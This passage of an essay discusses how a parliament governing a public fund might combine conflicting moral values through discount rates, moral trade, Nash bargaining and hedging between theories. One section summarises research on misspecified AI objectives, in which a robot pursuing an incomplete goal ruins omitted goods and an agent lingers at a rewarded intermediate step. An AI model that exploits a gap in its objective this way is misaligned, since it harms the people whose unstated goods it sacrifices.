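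Spurious unanimity can also arise over the discount rate. Suppose one member sets δ at 0 and expects growth of 2 percent, while another sets δ at 2 percent and expects no growth. With η at 1, both recommend 2 percent. If better evidence persuades them both that growth will be 1 percent, their rates become 1 and 3 percent, and they value a million-dollar harm in 200 years at $137,000 and $2,700 respectively. In the survey of economists, growth forecasts ranged from minus 2 to plus 5 percent, so some of the support for 2 percent could come from similar offsetting disagreements. The parliament can check for this by asking members for their forecasts separately, settling on a shared one as far as the evidence allows, and only then combining their views on δ and η.

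Kurata and Nakamura found that people can be misled even when they share the same doubts. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both of them. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In the other, it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both think the chance of the first state is between 20 and 80 percent. Ann would expect to gain 10 from the reform if the chance were 80 percent, and Bob would expect to gain 10 if it were 20 percent. Neither can rule out that the reform is better for them, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good.

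With equal weights, the status quo is better than the reform at every probability, because under the reform one of them loses 70 and the other gains 30 whichever state occurs. Society can therefore judge between the two options even though Ann and Bob both withhold judgement. They are both unsure only because she is thinking of one end of the range of probabilities and he of the other. Kurata and Nakamura conclude that society should respect this kind of agreement only when people have the same tastes about the outcomes. In those cases, society also has to take each person's range of probabilities seriously instead of picking a convenient figure from one range.

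Their work is a reason to pay attention to people who decline to answer, such as the 14 philosophers who gave no numbers. A committee that reports only the median answer treats those people as if they had no view.

### Official rates in Britain and the United States

Britain recently changed its discount rate, and the change shows how one official number combines facts and values. The Treasury's guidance had set the rate at 3.5 percent, using a δ of 0.5 percent, an η of 1, growth of 2 percent and a further 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. According to HM Treasury, the rate fell to 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 percent after that.

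The Treasury then commissioned a review from two economists who had also worked on both of the expert surveys. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended these changes:

| Part of the rate | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe | +1% | none |
| Risk of rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |

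The new values give 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent. The lower growth forecast alone would have cut the rate by half a point, but the higher η, which is partly a value judgement, restored most of that. Freeman and Groom compared the result with government bond yields, surveys and foreign guidelines, and rounded it up to 2 percent. They added 1 percentage point for most public projects, which are riskier for society because they bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well. For projects that help most in a crisis, such as preparing for a pandemic, they subtracted half a point from the 2 percent to get 1.5 percent.

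In September 2026, Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury would cut the rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. According to the University of York (2026), the government confirmed the cut in its autumn Budget, accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. Freeman and Groom had also proposed rates of 2.5 percent after year 30 and 2.25 percent after year 75. Under their full schedule, the present value of a million-dollar harm in 100 years would rise from about $51,000 to about $78,000.

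In the United States, the 2025 executive order called for a return to discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. Reporting two results avoids combining the views behind them, but someone still has to decide when the results conflict. A project that costs $300,000 today and prevents a $1 million harm in 30 years passes at 3 percent, because the harm's present value is $412,000, but fails at 7 percent, because the present value is $131,000.

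Freeman and Groom advised the British Treasury to state one rate, rather than several, for each combination of risk and time, and to stop rerunning its calculations for very long projects with δ set to zero. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits of such projects year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately. The fund's parliament could do the same by publishing a table of expected payouts for each decade next to any rate it adopts. Members who disagree about the rate could then at least see which generation loses from the compromise.

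## Bargaining and trade between value systems

A single discount rate gives every party the same payout rule, possibly one that none of them would have chosen. The parties could instead look for an arrangement that gives each most of what it wants, as people with different tastes do when they trade.

### Moral trade

A moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better according to each party's values, even though those values differ. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria, a vegetarian, wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat for as long as Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither changes the other's mind. Paul gives up a small convenience, and in return Victoria gives several hundred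 dollars a year to a cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

People with opposed aims can also trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to campaigns on a gun control bill, Rebecca against it and Christopher for it. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then regards the two campaign gifts together as worth $500 to their own side, and should prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

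Politicians often make such trades. A small party that holds the balance of power may vote for several government bills in return for the one policy it cares about most. Voters have also traded. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, and each agreed to vote for the other's candidate. This gave Gore votes where they might decide the result without reducing the national total Nader needed to qualify for federal funding. A federal appeals court later held that such swaps were legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge tried to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

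The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is sticking to his diet and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Receipts and forfeitable deposits can discourage cheating, but no contract can establish what Paul would have done without the deal. In a parliament, a party might pretend to oppose a clinic it likes so that others will offer it something in return for its vote. Ord mentions a worse possibility, that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks people would stop offering such deals if the deals made things worse overall.

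### How to divide the gains

Victoria and Paul might both have preferred a deal at 2 percent of her income to no deal at all, so they need some way to choose between 1 and 2. The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. His method starts from the no-deal outcome, which is whatever will happen if the talks fail. If a deal is worth u to a party and the no-deal outcome is worth d, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that gives the highest value of

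(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among the deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, illustrate how this favours equal gains. A deal that gives each party a gain of 4 scores 16, while one that gives them gains of 2 and 6 scores only 12.

Nash proved that his is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- No other available deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
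- Parties with the same preferences and the same no-deal outcome do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have won makes no difference.
- Changing the scale on which a party measures its own utility makes no difference.

The condition about scales avoids the difficulty of comparing strength of feeling between people, which arises when a parliament adds up utilities. A party gains nothing by multiplying all its scores by ten, but it can still lie about how much it cares about one issue compared with another.

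Kaczmarek and colleagues wrote about a single person torn between moral theories, but their arithmetic applies equally to two parties that each control half of a budget. One party thinks the world needs more people and would fund fertility treatment. The other thinks having children is wrong and would fund contraception. Each rates spending the whole budget on its own cause at 10, on the other's cause at −10, and on malaria nets at 3. If each spends its half on its own cause, both end up at 0. The Nash bargaining solution is to spend the whole budget on nets, which gives each party 3.

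Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version of the Nash bargaining solution for parties of unequal weight. It raises each party's gain to the power of that party's share of the total weight, then picks the option with the highest product. Suppose two parties each have a favourite option worth 1 to them and 0 to the other, a compromise is worth 0.7 to both, and no deal is worth 0. If the parties can also agree to lotteries between these options, the method chooses the compromise as long as neither party has more than 70 percent of the weight. Under majority rule, a party with 60 percent could take its favourite.

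### Satiable and linear values

How much a bargain can achieve depends largely on how quickly resources satisfy each party. Suppose a society has 100 units of land. People who hold view A want to preserve a few sacred sites, which take up 1 unit, and have no use for more, so their values are satiable. People who hold view B want forest and gain equally from every added unit, so their values are linear.

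If A and B toss a coin for control of all the land, each has an even chance of getting everything it wants or nothing, so each can expect 0.5 of its ideal. If they instead agree to give A 1 unit and B 99, A gets 1.0 of its ideal and B gets 0.99. With the coin toss as the no-deal outcome, this division has a Nash score of 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, the highest of any division.

Now suppose that view C wants monasteries and, like B, gains equally from every unit of land. If B and C split the land, each gets 0.5, the same as the expected value of a coin toss for all of it, but with less risk. They can do better only if they find something that both value. If each considers monasteries set in woodland 80 percent as good as its own ideal, using all the land that way gives both 0.8.

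| Views | Coin toss | Division of the land | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (satiable) and B (linear) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.99 | Not needed |
| B and C (both linear) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

A linear view can do well with very few supporters if most other people's values are satiable. Forethought's essay *The value of moral diversity* models a world in which most people want only a modest amount nearby and would give up the rest for little in return. Suppose a parliament of 100 members is dividing 100 units of land, and 98 of them are each content with half a unit. A lone member with a linear view could get all of the remaining 51 units, but if another member has an incompatible linear view, they would probably get about 25 each. One rival linear view may therefore reduce a linear view's share more than dozens of satiable members would.

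### When trade gains most

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this reasoning on a much larger scale in their Forethought essay on moral convergence. They imagine a future in which people with ordinary ideas of a good society live in the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, settle every other galaxy that people can reach. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine.

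Moorhouse and MacAskill expect large gains from trade when groups want different natural resources, care about different places, or differ in patience or willingness to take risks. They also expect gains when the same resources can serve two ideals at once. For example, people who care only about pleasure and people who care mainly about wisdom might both be happy with a society whose members are blissful and wise.

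Linear views probably gain least from trading with one another. Each may have a very particular idea of the best use of every unit of resources, so a compromise between two of them could be nearly worthless to both. People whose views look similar may therefore have little to trade. Suppose Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no single act of worship would satisfy both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so either of them could more easily reach a deal with her, perhaps by building a temple away from the wetlands in return for her support. If this is right, two religious parties in the fund's parliament might find it easier to bargain with the greens than with each other.

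The outcome also depends on how many questions the parties settle at once. Suppose the greens care a lot about a ban on investing in factory farms and a little about early payouts, while a pensioners' party has the opposite priorities. In an example with the same structure, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give each side 10 points for winning both issues, 9 for winning only the one it cares about most, −9 for winning only the other, and −10 for losing both. If the parties toss a coin over each issue separately, both can expect 0 points. If they negotiate over both issues together, each wins its main issue and gets 9.

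The Nash method's answer changes with the size of the package being negotiated. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a weakness, because nobody can bargain over everything at once. For the parliament, this dependence on size is a good reason to negotiate the charter as a whole. But party leaders can then hide a bad clause in a package that members have to accept or reject in full.

### Goods that many people value a little

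A bargain between two parties with linear values and equal shares can at most double what each gets. Much larger gains are possible when many people share a weak concern. For example, Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *Moral public goods* describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, and cares roughly as much about himself as about all the peasants combined.

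Suppose a society has a thousand nobles, and an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. Each noble gives a peasant's welfare a millionth of the weight he gives his own, so he values a dollar given to a peasant at one cent and keeps his money. If every noble gave a dollar, each would lose one dollar but value the peasants' total gains at ten dollars. Each noble would therefore be better off, by his own values, under a tax that made them all give, even though none of them would give alone.

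Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill develop the idea in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). They define a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. If N people contribute equally, and each values a dollar spent on the shared good at a fraction m of a dollar spent on their own projects, then they all gain when

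N × m > 1

For the nobles, N × m is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. In the essay's main example, a million people value the shared good a thousandth as much as their private projects, so cooperation makes each of them a thousand times better off. In another example, ten billion people with $100 trillion between them care very little about a shared good. They spend nothing on it when they act alone and $99 trillion when they act together. A single ruler with the same preferences and all the money would also spend nothing on it, because nobody would match his contribution.

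Each person would rather let the others pay for shared goods. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If only 90 percent have to sign, people can hold back and hope that enough others will sign. Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill looked for a voluntary scheme without these faults and didn't find one. They conclude that the best method so far is a government that taxes people for shared goods they vote for, even though some will pay for things they don't value.

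Their result also depends on how people respond to a better bargain. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes regardless of how much good the money does, and if that continues, cooperation will not lead them to give more. People might also prefer to cooperate within a smaller group. A nationalist who values his country's good a hundred times as much as humanity's would rather pool money with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. A widely shared aim can also be a bad one, such as punishing wrongdoers too harshly.

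### Several agreements instead of one

Some groups may not need a common position. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts people into groups and finds a separate agreement for each. It represents a person's value system as a table of how well each option serves each value, plus a set of weights for the values. Each person also has a limit on how far an agreement may depart from their own view. The method links people whose views are close enough and gradually moves their figures towards one another, while pulling each person's figures back towards where they started. It cuts a link if the gap becomes too wide and adds links where views have come closer. People who remain linked end up with the same table and weights.

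Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on data from 876 people who took part in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the tightest limit, the method produced 45 groups, one of them large and many with a single member. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. They thought eight best balanced satisfying people with keeping the result easy to understand. One of the eight groups ranked supplying the whole country with sustainable energy first among six policies, and another ranked it last. In a second test, on attitudes to religion, divorce and gay parents in 36 European countries, an intermediate limit put most of Western Europe in one group, and Italy, Portugal and most of Eastern Europe in another.

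The results were closer to people's own views when there were more groups, as expected, since giving each of the 876 people their own group would have produced a perfect match. The municipality also still has to decide what to build. Groups can have separate budgets, and sometimes separate rules for separate districts, but a decision about a shared river affects all of them. The method groups people who already agree, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the largest gains from trade between people who want different things. The parliament could use the method to find out which parties exist, and then let those parties bargain.

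### Power and threats

The Nash solution gives more to a party that can do well without a deal, whatever its values are. For example, when two parties with linear values are dividing 100 units and would waste some of them in a dispute if talks failed, the party that would keep more after the dispute also gets more in the deal.

| Situation | No-deal outcome | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 30 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
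| Unequal power | 10 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
| Equal power, then a threat | 10 and 29 | 40.5 and 59.5 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that outcomes depend on who has power and on what happens without an agreement. They add that a majority may ban something a minority values highly, and that if only a few people hold power, some views will have nobody to bargain for them. *The value of moral diversity* estimates that between ten thousand and a million people should share power for such bargains to work well. The estimate rests on guesses, and Forethought's researcher thinks the true figure is probably higher.

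A constitution can reduce the influence of power by fixing what happens if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two such outcomes, a lottery in which each view's chance of taking control equals its weight and a fixed fallback such as doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each view a share of the budget in proportion to its weight, which it can then spend or trade. If the parliament adopted their rule, a party's share would depend on how many supporters it has, not on how wealthy they are. But powerful people would first have to accept the constitution.

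The last row of the table shows how a threat can benefit the party making it. That party lowers its own no-deal outcome by one unit and the other side's by 20, and ends up 9.5 units better off without carrying out the threat. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he does, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

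Threats that people carry out could do far more damage. If suffering counts for more than happiness, a small share of resources spent on cruelty might cancel out all the good that the rest achieves. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that there is little public research on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

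The parliament has an easier task, because it controls what happens to the fund if talks fail. If the charter fixes the no-deal outcome at 30 units each, a party can't improve its share by threatening to wreck the other's projects. It could still make threats about matters outside the fund.

### People who cannot bargain

Victoria could make a deal on behalf of animals because she, unlike the animals, had something that Paul wanted. Ord points out that a moral trade is sure to improve the world only by the standards of the people who make it. For example, two parties could agree to spend the fund's whole $100 billion on pensions and schools for people alive today, and people born in 2150 could not object.

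One reply is that other people will bargain for those who can't. If most people care little about some group's welfare but could improve it at low cost, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a minority who care more to pay them to do so. This is better than nothing, but people who object to cruelty would have to pay those who don't, and the protection would end when the payers ran out of money or interest. Moorhouse and MacAskill also observe that many past reforms came about because mistreated people protested and went on strike, which animals such as chickens can't do.

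Proxies with a budget would be more secure. If the charter gave a proxy for animals 1 percent of a $1 billion annual payout, the proxy would have $10 million a year to spend or trade. It could then pay farmers to keep hens in better conditions without asking the greens for money.

Future citizens are harder to represent by proxy, since they would have most of the votes if every person counted equally. The charter could instead protect them by setting what happens when the parties fail to agree. In that case, the managers would pay out no more than the fund's return after inflation. The living could then spend the capital only through a deal, and the charter could require a proxy for future citizens to consent to any such deal.

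### Values that forbid a bargain

Some citizens hold values that they refuse to trade. Someone who believes that forced labour is always wrong won't accept a mine that uses it in return for ten clinics. The Nash method also requires them to put a number on each, which they may refuse to do.

Ord replies that people with absolute duties can still trade over anything their duties neither require nor forbid. None of his examples requires anyone to break such a duty, and a person who would never lie or break a promise is an unusually good trading partner. He answers the objection that good deeds done for payment have no moral worth by noting that the poor still benefit from the money. He also mentions Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they first do them for the wrong reasons. After some years without meat, Paul might come to feel the compassion for animals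 that he lacked when he made the deal.

These replies don't help when two absolute duties conflict. If one party believes that the fund must never pay for abortions and another believes that every public clinic must offer them, no package will satisfy both. The parliament can leave clinics that offer abortions to the ordinary budget, or vote, but either way one side will believe that the state is doing something terrible. The parliament can at least exclude from the bargaining the bans that nearly all parties accept, such as those on slavery and torture. Otherwise a party could demand something in return for leaving them in place.

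### A bargain over the payout

The payout rule suits bargaining better because the parties differ mainly in patience. Suppose two equal parties both accept the Ramsey rule with η = 1. The early party discounts later well-being by 3 percent a year and so wants a constant payout, while the late party discounts it by 1 percent a year and wants a payout that starts lower and grows. Both care about the total payout, whoever receives it, and expect the fund to last indefinitely. Each party scores its own plan at 1 and the other's at 0, so a coin toss between the plans is worth 0.5 to each.

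They could instead divide the money into two accounts, one that follows the early party's rule and one that follows the late party's.

| Arrangement | First payout | Payout in year 200 | Early party's score | Late party's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early party's plan | $3 billion | $3 billion | 1 | 0 |
| Late party's plan | $1 billion | $52 billion | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | $3 or $1 billion | $3 or $52 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
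| $50 billion in each account | $2 billion | $28 billion | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| $66 billion early, $34 billion late | $2.3 billion | $20 billion | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Both parties do better under either division than under the coin toss, because the early party cares most about the first decades and the late party about the distant ones. The last row is the Nash solution if the parties toss a coin when they fail to agree. If the law instead gave each party an account of $50 billion whenever talks failed, and held each party to its own rule, the late party would already have 0.89 without a deal and would refuse any deal that gave it less.

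The gains depend on a binding charter that fixes both parties' spending schedules. Once the late party's account is safe, the early party has a reason to spend its own faster than agreed, since the other account will provide for later recipients. The late party is tempted to save more than agreed because the early recipients already have enough.

Even then, the balance between the accounts will shift. Under the Nash solution, the late party's account grows from 34 percent of the fund to about 96 percent after 200 years. The impatient citizens of that time may well want to renegotiate, as with Millner and Heal's changing weights.

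## What it costs to commit to one narrow theory

Bargains take work to keep up, and no party gets everything it wants. Some members will therefore ask why the parliament doesn't just write the best moral theory into the charter. The usual candidate is total utilitarianism, which holds that an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being.

### The case for commitment

A narrow theory gives clear guidance. If the charter required managers to maximise total well-being, they could compare clinics, motorways and flood defences on one scale, and auditors could check their reasoning. A long list of shared values provides no such scale, so managers could use it to justify almost anything.

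The theory may also be right, and then compromise could waste most of the money. Suppose ten parties each favour a different project, each thinks the other nine are worthless, and one of them is right. If every party gets a tenth of the money, the country achieves 10 percent of the possible good. If the members think one party has a 30 percent chance of being right and give it all the money, they can expect to achieve 30 percent of the possible good.

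This argument works for linear values. If the good a project does instead grows with the square root of spending, a tenth of the money achieves about 32 percent of the possible good. An equal division then achieves about 32 percent whichever party is right, slightly better than the bet.

The best uses of resources may be far better than merely good ones. The essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, written partly with Moorhouse) cites a survey that asked people to compare the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense. More than half said the top one was at least twice as intense. If the value of projects varies as sharply, a fund that backs ten decent ones may achieve much less than a fund that backs the best.

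In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen assumes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years with at least a billion people alive at any time, which gives 10^16 future lives. He cites Bostrom's calculation that, for a total utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. A member who believes this will regard money spent on pensions as a terrible loss.

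### Goods that the charter leaves out

One danger of a narrow charter is that the managers will follow it exactly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mathematically models a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal, and compares the situation to that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. The same reasoning applies to a parliament that instructs a fund.

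In the paper's main example, the designers of a website care about four things but tell their system to pursue only two. The same formulas fit a country that cares about income, health, wild land and community life. The overall value is the sum of the four scores, and because all four compete for the same resources, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the country's charter mentions only income and health, which start low.

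| Stage | Income and health, each | Wild land and community life, each | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the charter looks like a success, because the country did have too little income and health. But the managers keep going until they score as high as possible on the goods in the charter, and by then the country is worse off than when they started.

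The damage stops there because wild land and community life can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem deals with goods that can become much worse, as water can go from unpleasant to deadly. Pick any level of overall value u, however low. If even one omitted good can fall far enough, then anyone who pushes the named goods towards their maximum will end up at u or below. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

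- People always want more of each good.
- The goods share a limit, so that past some point more of one means less of another.
- For any level u, moving far enough in any direction makes the outcome either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted good can fall low enough to bring overall value down to u.
- Whoever pursues the goal never stops short of the maximum.

The third assumption holds, for example, when each extra unit of a good adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, people could pursue at least one incomplete goal to the limit without ruin.

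A fund that pays out $1 billion a year has far less power than the theorem assumes, and a country's other laws would protect some of what the charter omits. The danger grows if the payout reaches $52 billion. But a total utilitarian has a more basic reply, that her theory omits nothing. She thinks wild land matters only as far as it makes lives better. The theorem shows how much she could lose if she is mistaken, but it can't show that she is.

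She could also confuse means with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight confusion of this kind can do serious damage.

In the paper's example, an agent that pursues a large reward must then spend a very long time elsewhere, which lowers its average reward. If its instructions also give even a little credit for a step along the way, the agent gets a higher average by staying at that step forever. Similarly, if the charter gave the managers some credit for the size of the fund as well as for the good it does, they might do best by never spending anything.

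Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The managers could hold every good left out of the goal at its present level, so that any gain in income or health is a real gain, but they would need to know which goods to protect. Alternatively, the parliament could keep changing the goal to whichever goods people care about most at the time. This works if the managers waste nothing and change the country slowly enough for people to react, and if the charter can be revised. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works, including theirs, on limiting how hard anyone pursues an imperfect goal. The fund could do this by capping the share of the payout that any one aim may receive.

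### When one failure spoils the rest

The loss from omitting a good also depends on how goods combine. If a country scores 80 percent on each of five goods and their values add up, it achieves 80 percent of what it could. If their values multiply, it achieves 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

Suppose a narrow charter raises one of the five scores to 100 percent and lets another fall to 20. If the values add up, the result drops from 80 percent to 72. If they multiply, it drops from 33 percent to 10.

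In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may work more like a product of several factors. A future of happy, free people might fall far short of the ideal if they were all clones, and so might a diverse future of happy people without freedom. They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. Their simple model multiplies five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03.

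The model illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it is true. Real goods may partly replace one another, as when good friends make up for a low income, and they often rise and fall together. Even if goods don't multiply exactly, the parliament has reason for caution if it thinks that a few failures, such as widespread cruelty or the loss of all political freedom, would spoil much of whatever else the country achieved.

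### Demanding and easily satisfied theories

The other parties lose far more when a policy commits to some theories than to others. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "fussy" if few of the futures that people might reach without aiming at the best would achieve even half of the possible value, and "easygoing" if many would. They count a future as half as good as the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction.

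| How the theory counts value | What it takes to achieve half of what is possible | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Every resource adds equally, without limit | Nearly all the resources people can reach, put to almost the best use | Demanding |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Much the same, because humanity's part is too small to come near the limit | Demanding |
| What humanity adds has a limit, with good and bad counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Demanding |
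| What humanity adds has a limit, with bad subtracted from good first | A modest surplus of good | Easily satisfied |

A theory with a limit, as in the third row, is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars that puts one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad use, which amounts to one star system of misery. If one happy star system is enough to get more than halfway to the limit on good, then one miserable system gets more than halfway to the limit on bad, and cancels over half of everything the civilisation achieved.

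The theory in the last row avoids this problem but has another. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly balance the happiness elsewhere. Under this theory, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easily satisfied theories are probably wrong, though *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* quotes Moorhouse as saying that some rival views are "not totally doomed".

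Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion conflicts with a strong intuition. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, presents a choice between a guaranteed future of peace, freedom and plenty and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best possible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. They feel drawn to the guarantee but think the intuition is mistaken. A member of parliament could just as reasonably take the intuition as evidence against the demanding theories.

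MacAskill roughly estimates that humanity has a more than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but that the future, if people do survive, will be less than 10 percent as good as it could be. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing all risk to survival would gain 2 percent of the best possible value (20 percent of 10 percent), while making the future ideal whenever people survive would gain 72 percent (80 percent of 90 percent). He accepts that improving the future may be much harder than reducing the risk to survival.

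MacAskill concludes that committing today to some particular vision "would be a great mistake", although this might seem to be an argument for choosing the right theory now and pursuing it. If the target is small and nobody knows where it is, a firm commitment will probably miss it. If the fund committed to a demanding theory, that theory would take all its money, whereas an easily satisfied one would leave plenty for other aims.

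### A theory that values variety

Philosophers are still trying to fix problems in the leading narrow theories. In Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (April 2026), MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, tries to correct several faults of total utilitarianism. One is that the theory implies we should use fixed resources to make as many copies as possible of whichever kind of life produces the most well-being per unit of resources. MacAskill thinks a world of many different excellent lives would be better, even if the copies were slightly happier.

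On his view, each further life of a similar kind adds less value. In a simplified version, w units of well-being of one kind are worth

w / (w + 1)

Nine units of a single kind are then worth 0.9, while one unit of each of nine kinds is worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. (MacAskill's own example has nine kinds too, but each life also adds some value to similar kinds.)

Because the value of each kind has a ceiling, and so does the total, a tiny chance of a huge reward can't outweigh every certain good. The view can also avoid the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. For this, MacAskill has to assume that barely good lives cover only a small part of the range of valuable kinds. He admits that he chose such features partly because they give the answers he wants.

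The ceiling causes trouble when it applies to suffering. Suppose the world already contains 999 units of one kind of torment. By the same formula, adding another 1,000 units makes the world worse by only 0.0005. Adding 0.001 units of a new kind of pleasure would make it better by almost 0.001, so adding both would improve the world overall. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it the strongest argument against his view. He could set the ceiling high enough to make such cases very rare, but they would still be possible. If he instead removed the ceiling for suffering, tiny chances of vast suffering could outweigh everything else.

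The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety. *The reified referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one person eats the meal and the other gets an equally enjoyable massage. On MacAskill's view, the second world is better, even though neither person is better off in it.

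In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill answered that the value lies in the pattern of the whole world. He added that a rule against such values would also rule out valuing nature, art or knowledge for its own sake. The same rule counts against valuing equality, as acknowledged in the forum post. If one person in the sealed rooms has a welfare of 2 and the other has 10, neither feels the gap between them. People who accept Thornley's objection would therefore have to stop valuing more than just variety.

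A criticism that matters more to a parliament comes from Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which argues that variety is valuable because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, which Mill called "experiments in living". If so, no theorist can work out the best future in advance, whatever formula they use. The fund could act on this without mapping every possible experience, by paying for several kinds of school and comparing the results.

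### Hedging between theories

Members who are unsure which theory is right can compare options in more than one way. Suppose they must choose one programme for the fund and have divided their confidence among three theories. Each theory scores the programmes from 0 to 100:

| Programme | Total utilitarianism (50%) | Fairness to the poor (30%) | Respect for nature (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness | Worst regret |
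|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on preventing catastrophes | 100 | 10 | 20 | 57 | 80 |
| Clinics | 20 | 90 | 30 | 43 | 80 |
| Nature reserves | 10 | 20 | 90 | 29 | 90 |
| A mixture | 50 | 55 | 60 | 53.5 | 50 |

Expected choiceworthiness is the average of a programme's scores, weighted by the members' confidence in each theory. For research it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 57, the highest of the four programmes. Regret is the gap between a programme's score and the best score under the same theory. If fairness is the right theory, research scores 10 and the best programme scores 90, so choosing research carries a regret of 80. The mixture's regret is at most 50 under any of the theories.

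The two methods therefore give different answers. A member who wants the highest average should choose research, and one who wants to avoid a disastrous mistake should choose the mixture. A small shift in confidence would also reverse the ranking by average. If the members move five points from utilitarianism to fairness, research falls to 52.5 and the mixture rises to 53.75.

### When the theory with the highest stakes decides

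A total utilitarian could object that her theory's scores in the table should be 100 times larger because so many future lives are at stake. Research would then score 10,000 under her theory. Even a member with only 1 percent confidence in that theory, 79 percent in fairness and 20 percent in respect for nature would get the highest average for research, 112 against 105 for the mixture. Minimising regret would also favour research over the mixture, because the mixture's worst regret would rise to 5,000 while research's would stay at 80.

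Greaves and Ord found this pattern in population ethics. As the number of lives at stake grows, people who maximise expected value should increasingly choose as if total utilitarianism or a close relative were true, even if they think it unlikely. Suppose a member has 1 percent confidence in total utilitarianism, which counts each added happy life as a gain of 1. She puts the other 99 percent in a theory on which adding people does harm, but never more than 1,000 units. For N added lives, the expected value is

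0.01 × N − 0.99 × 1,000

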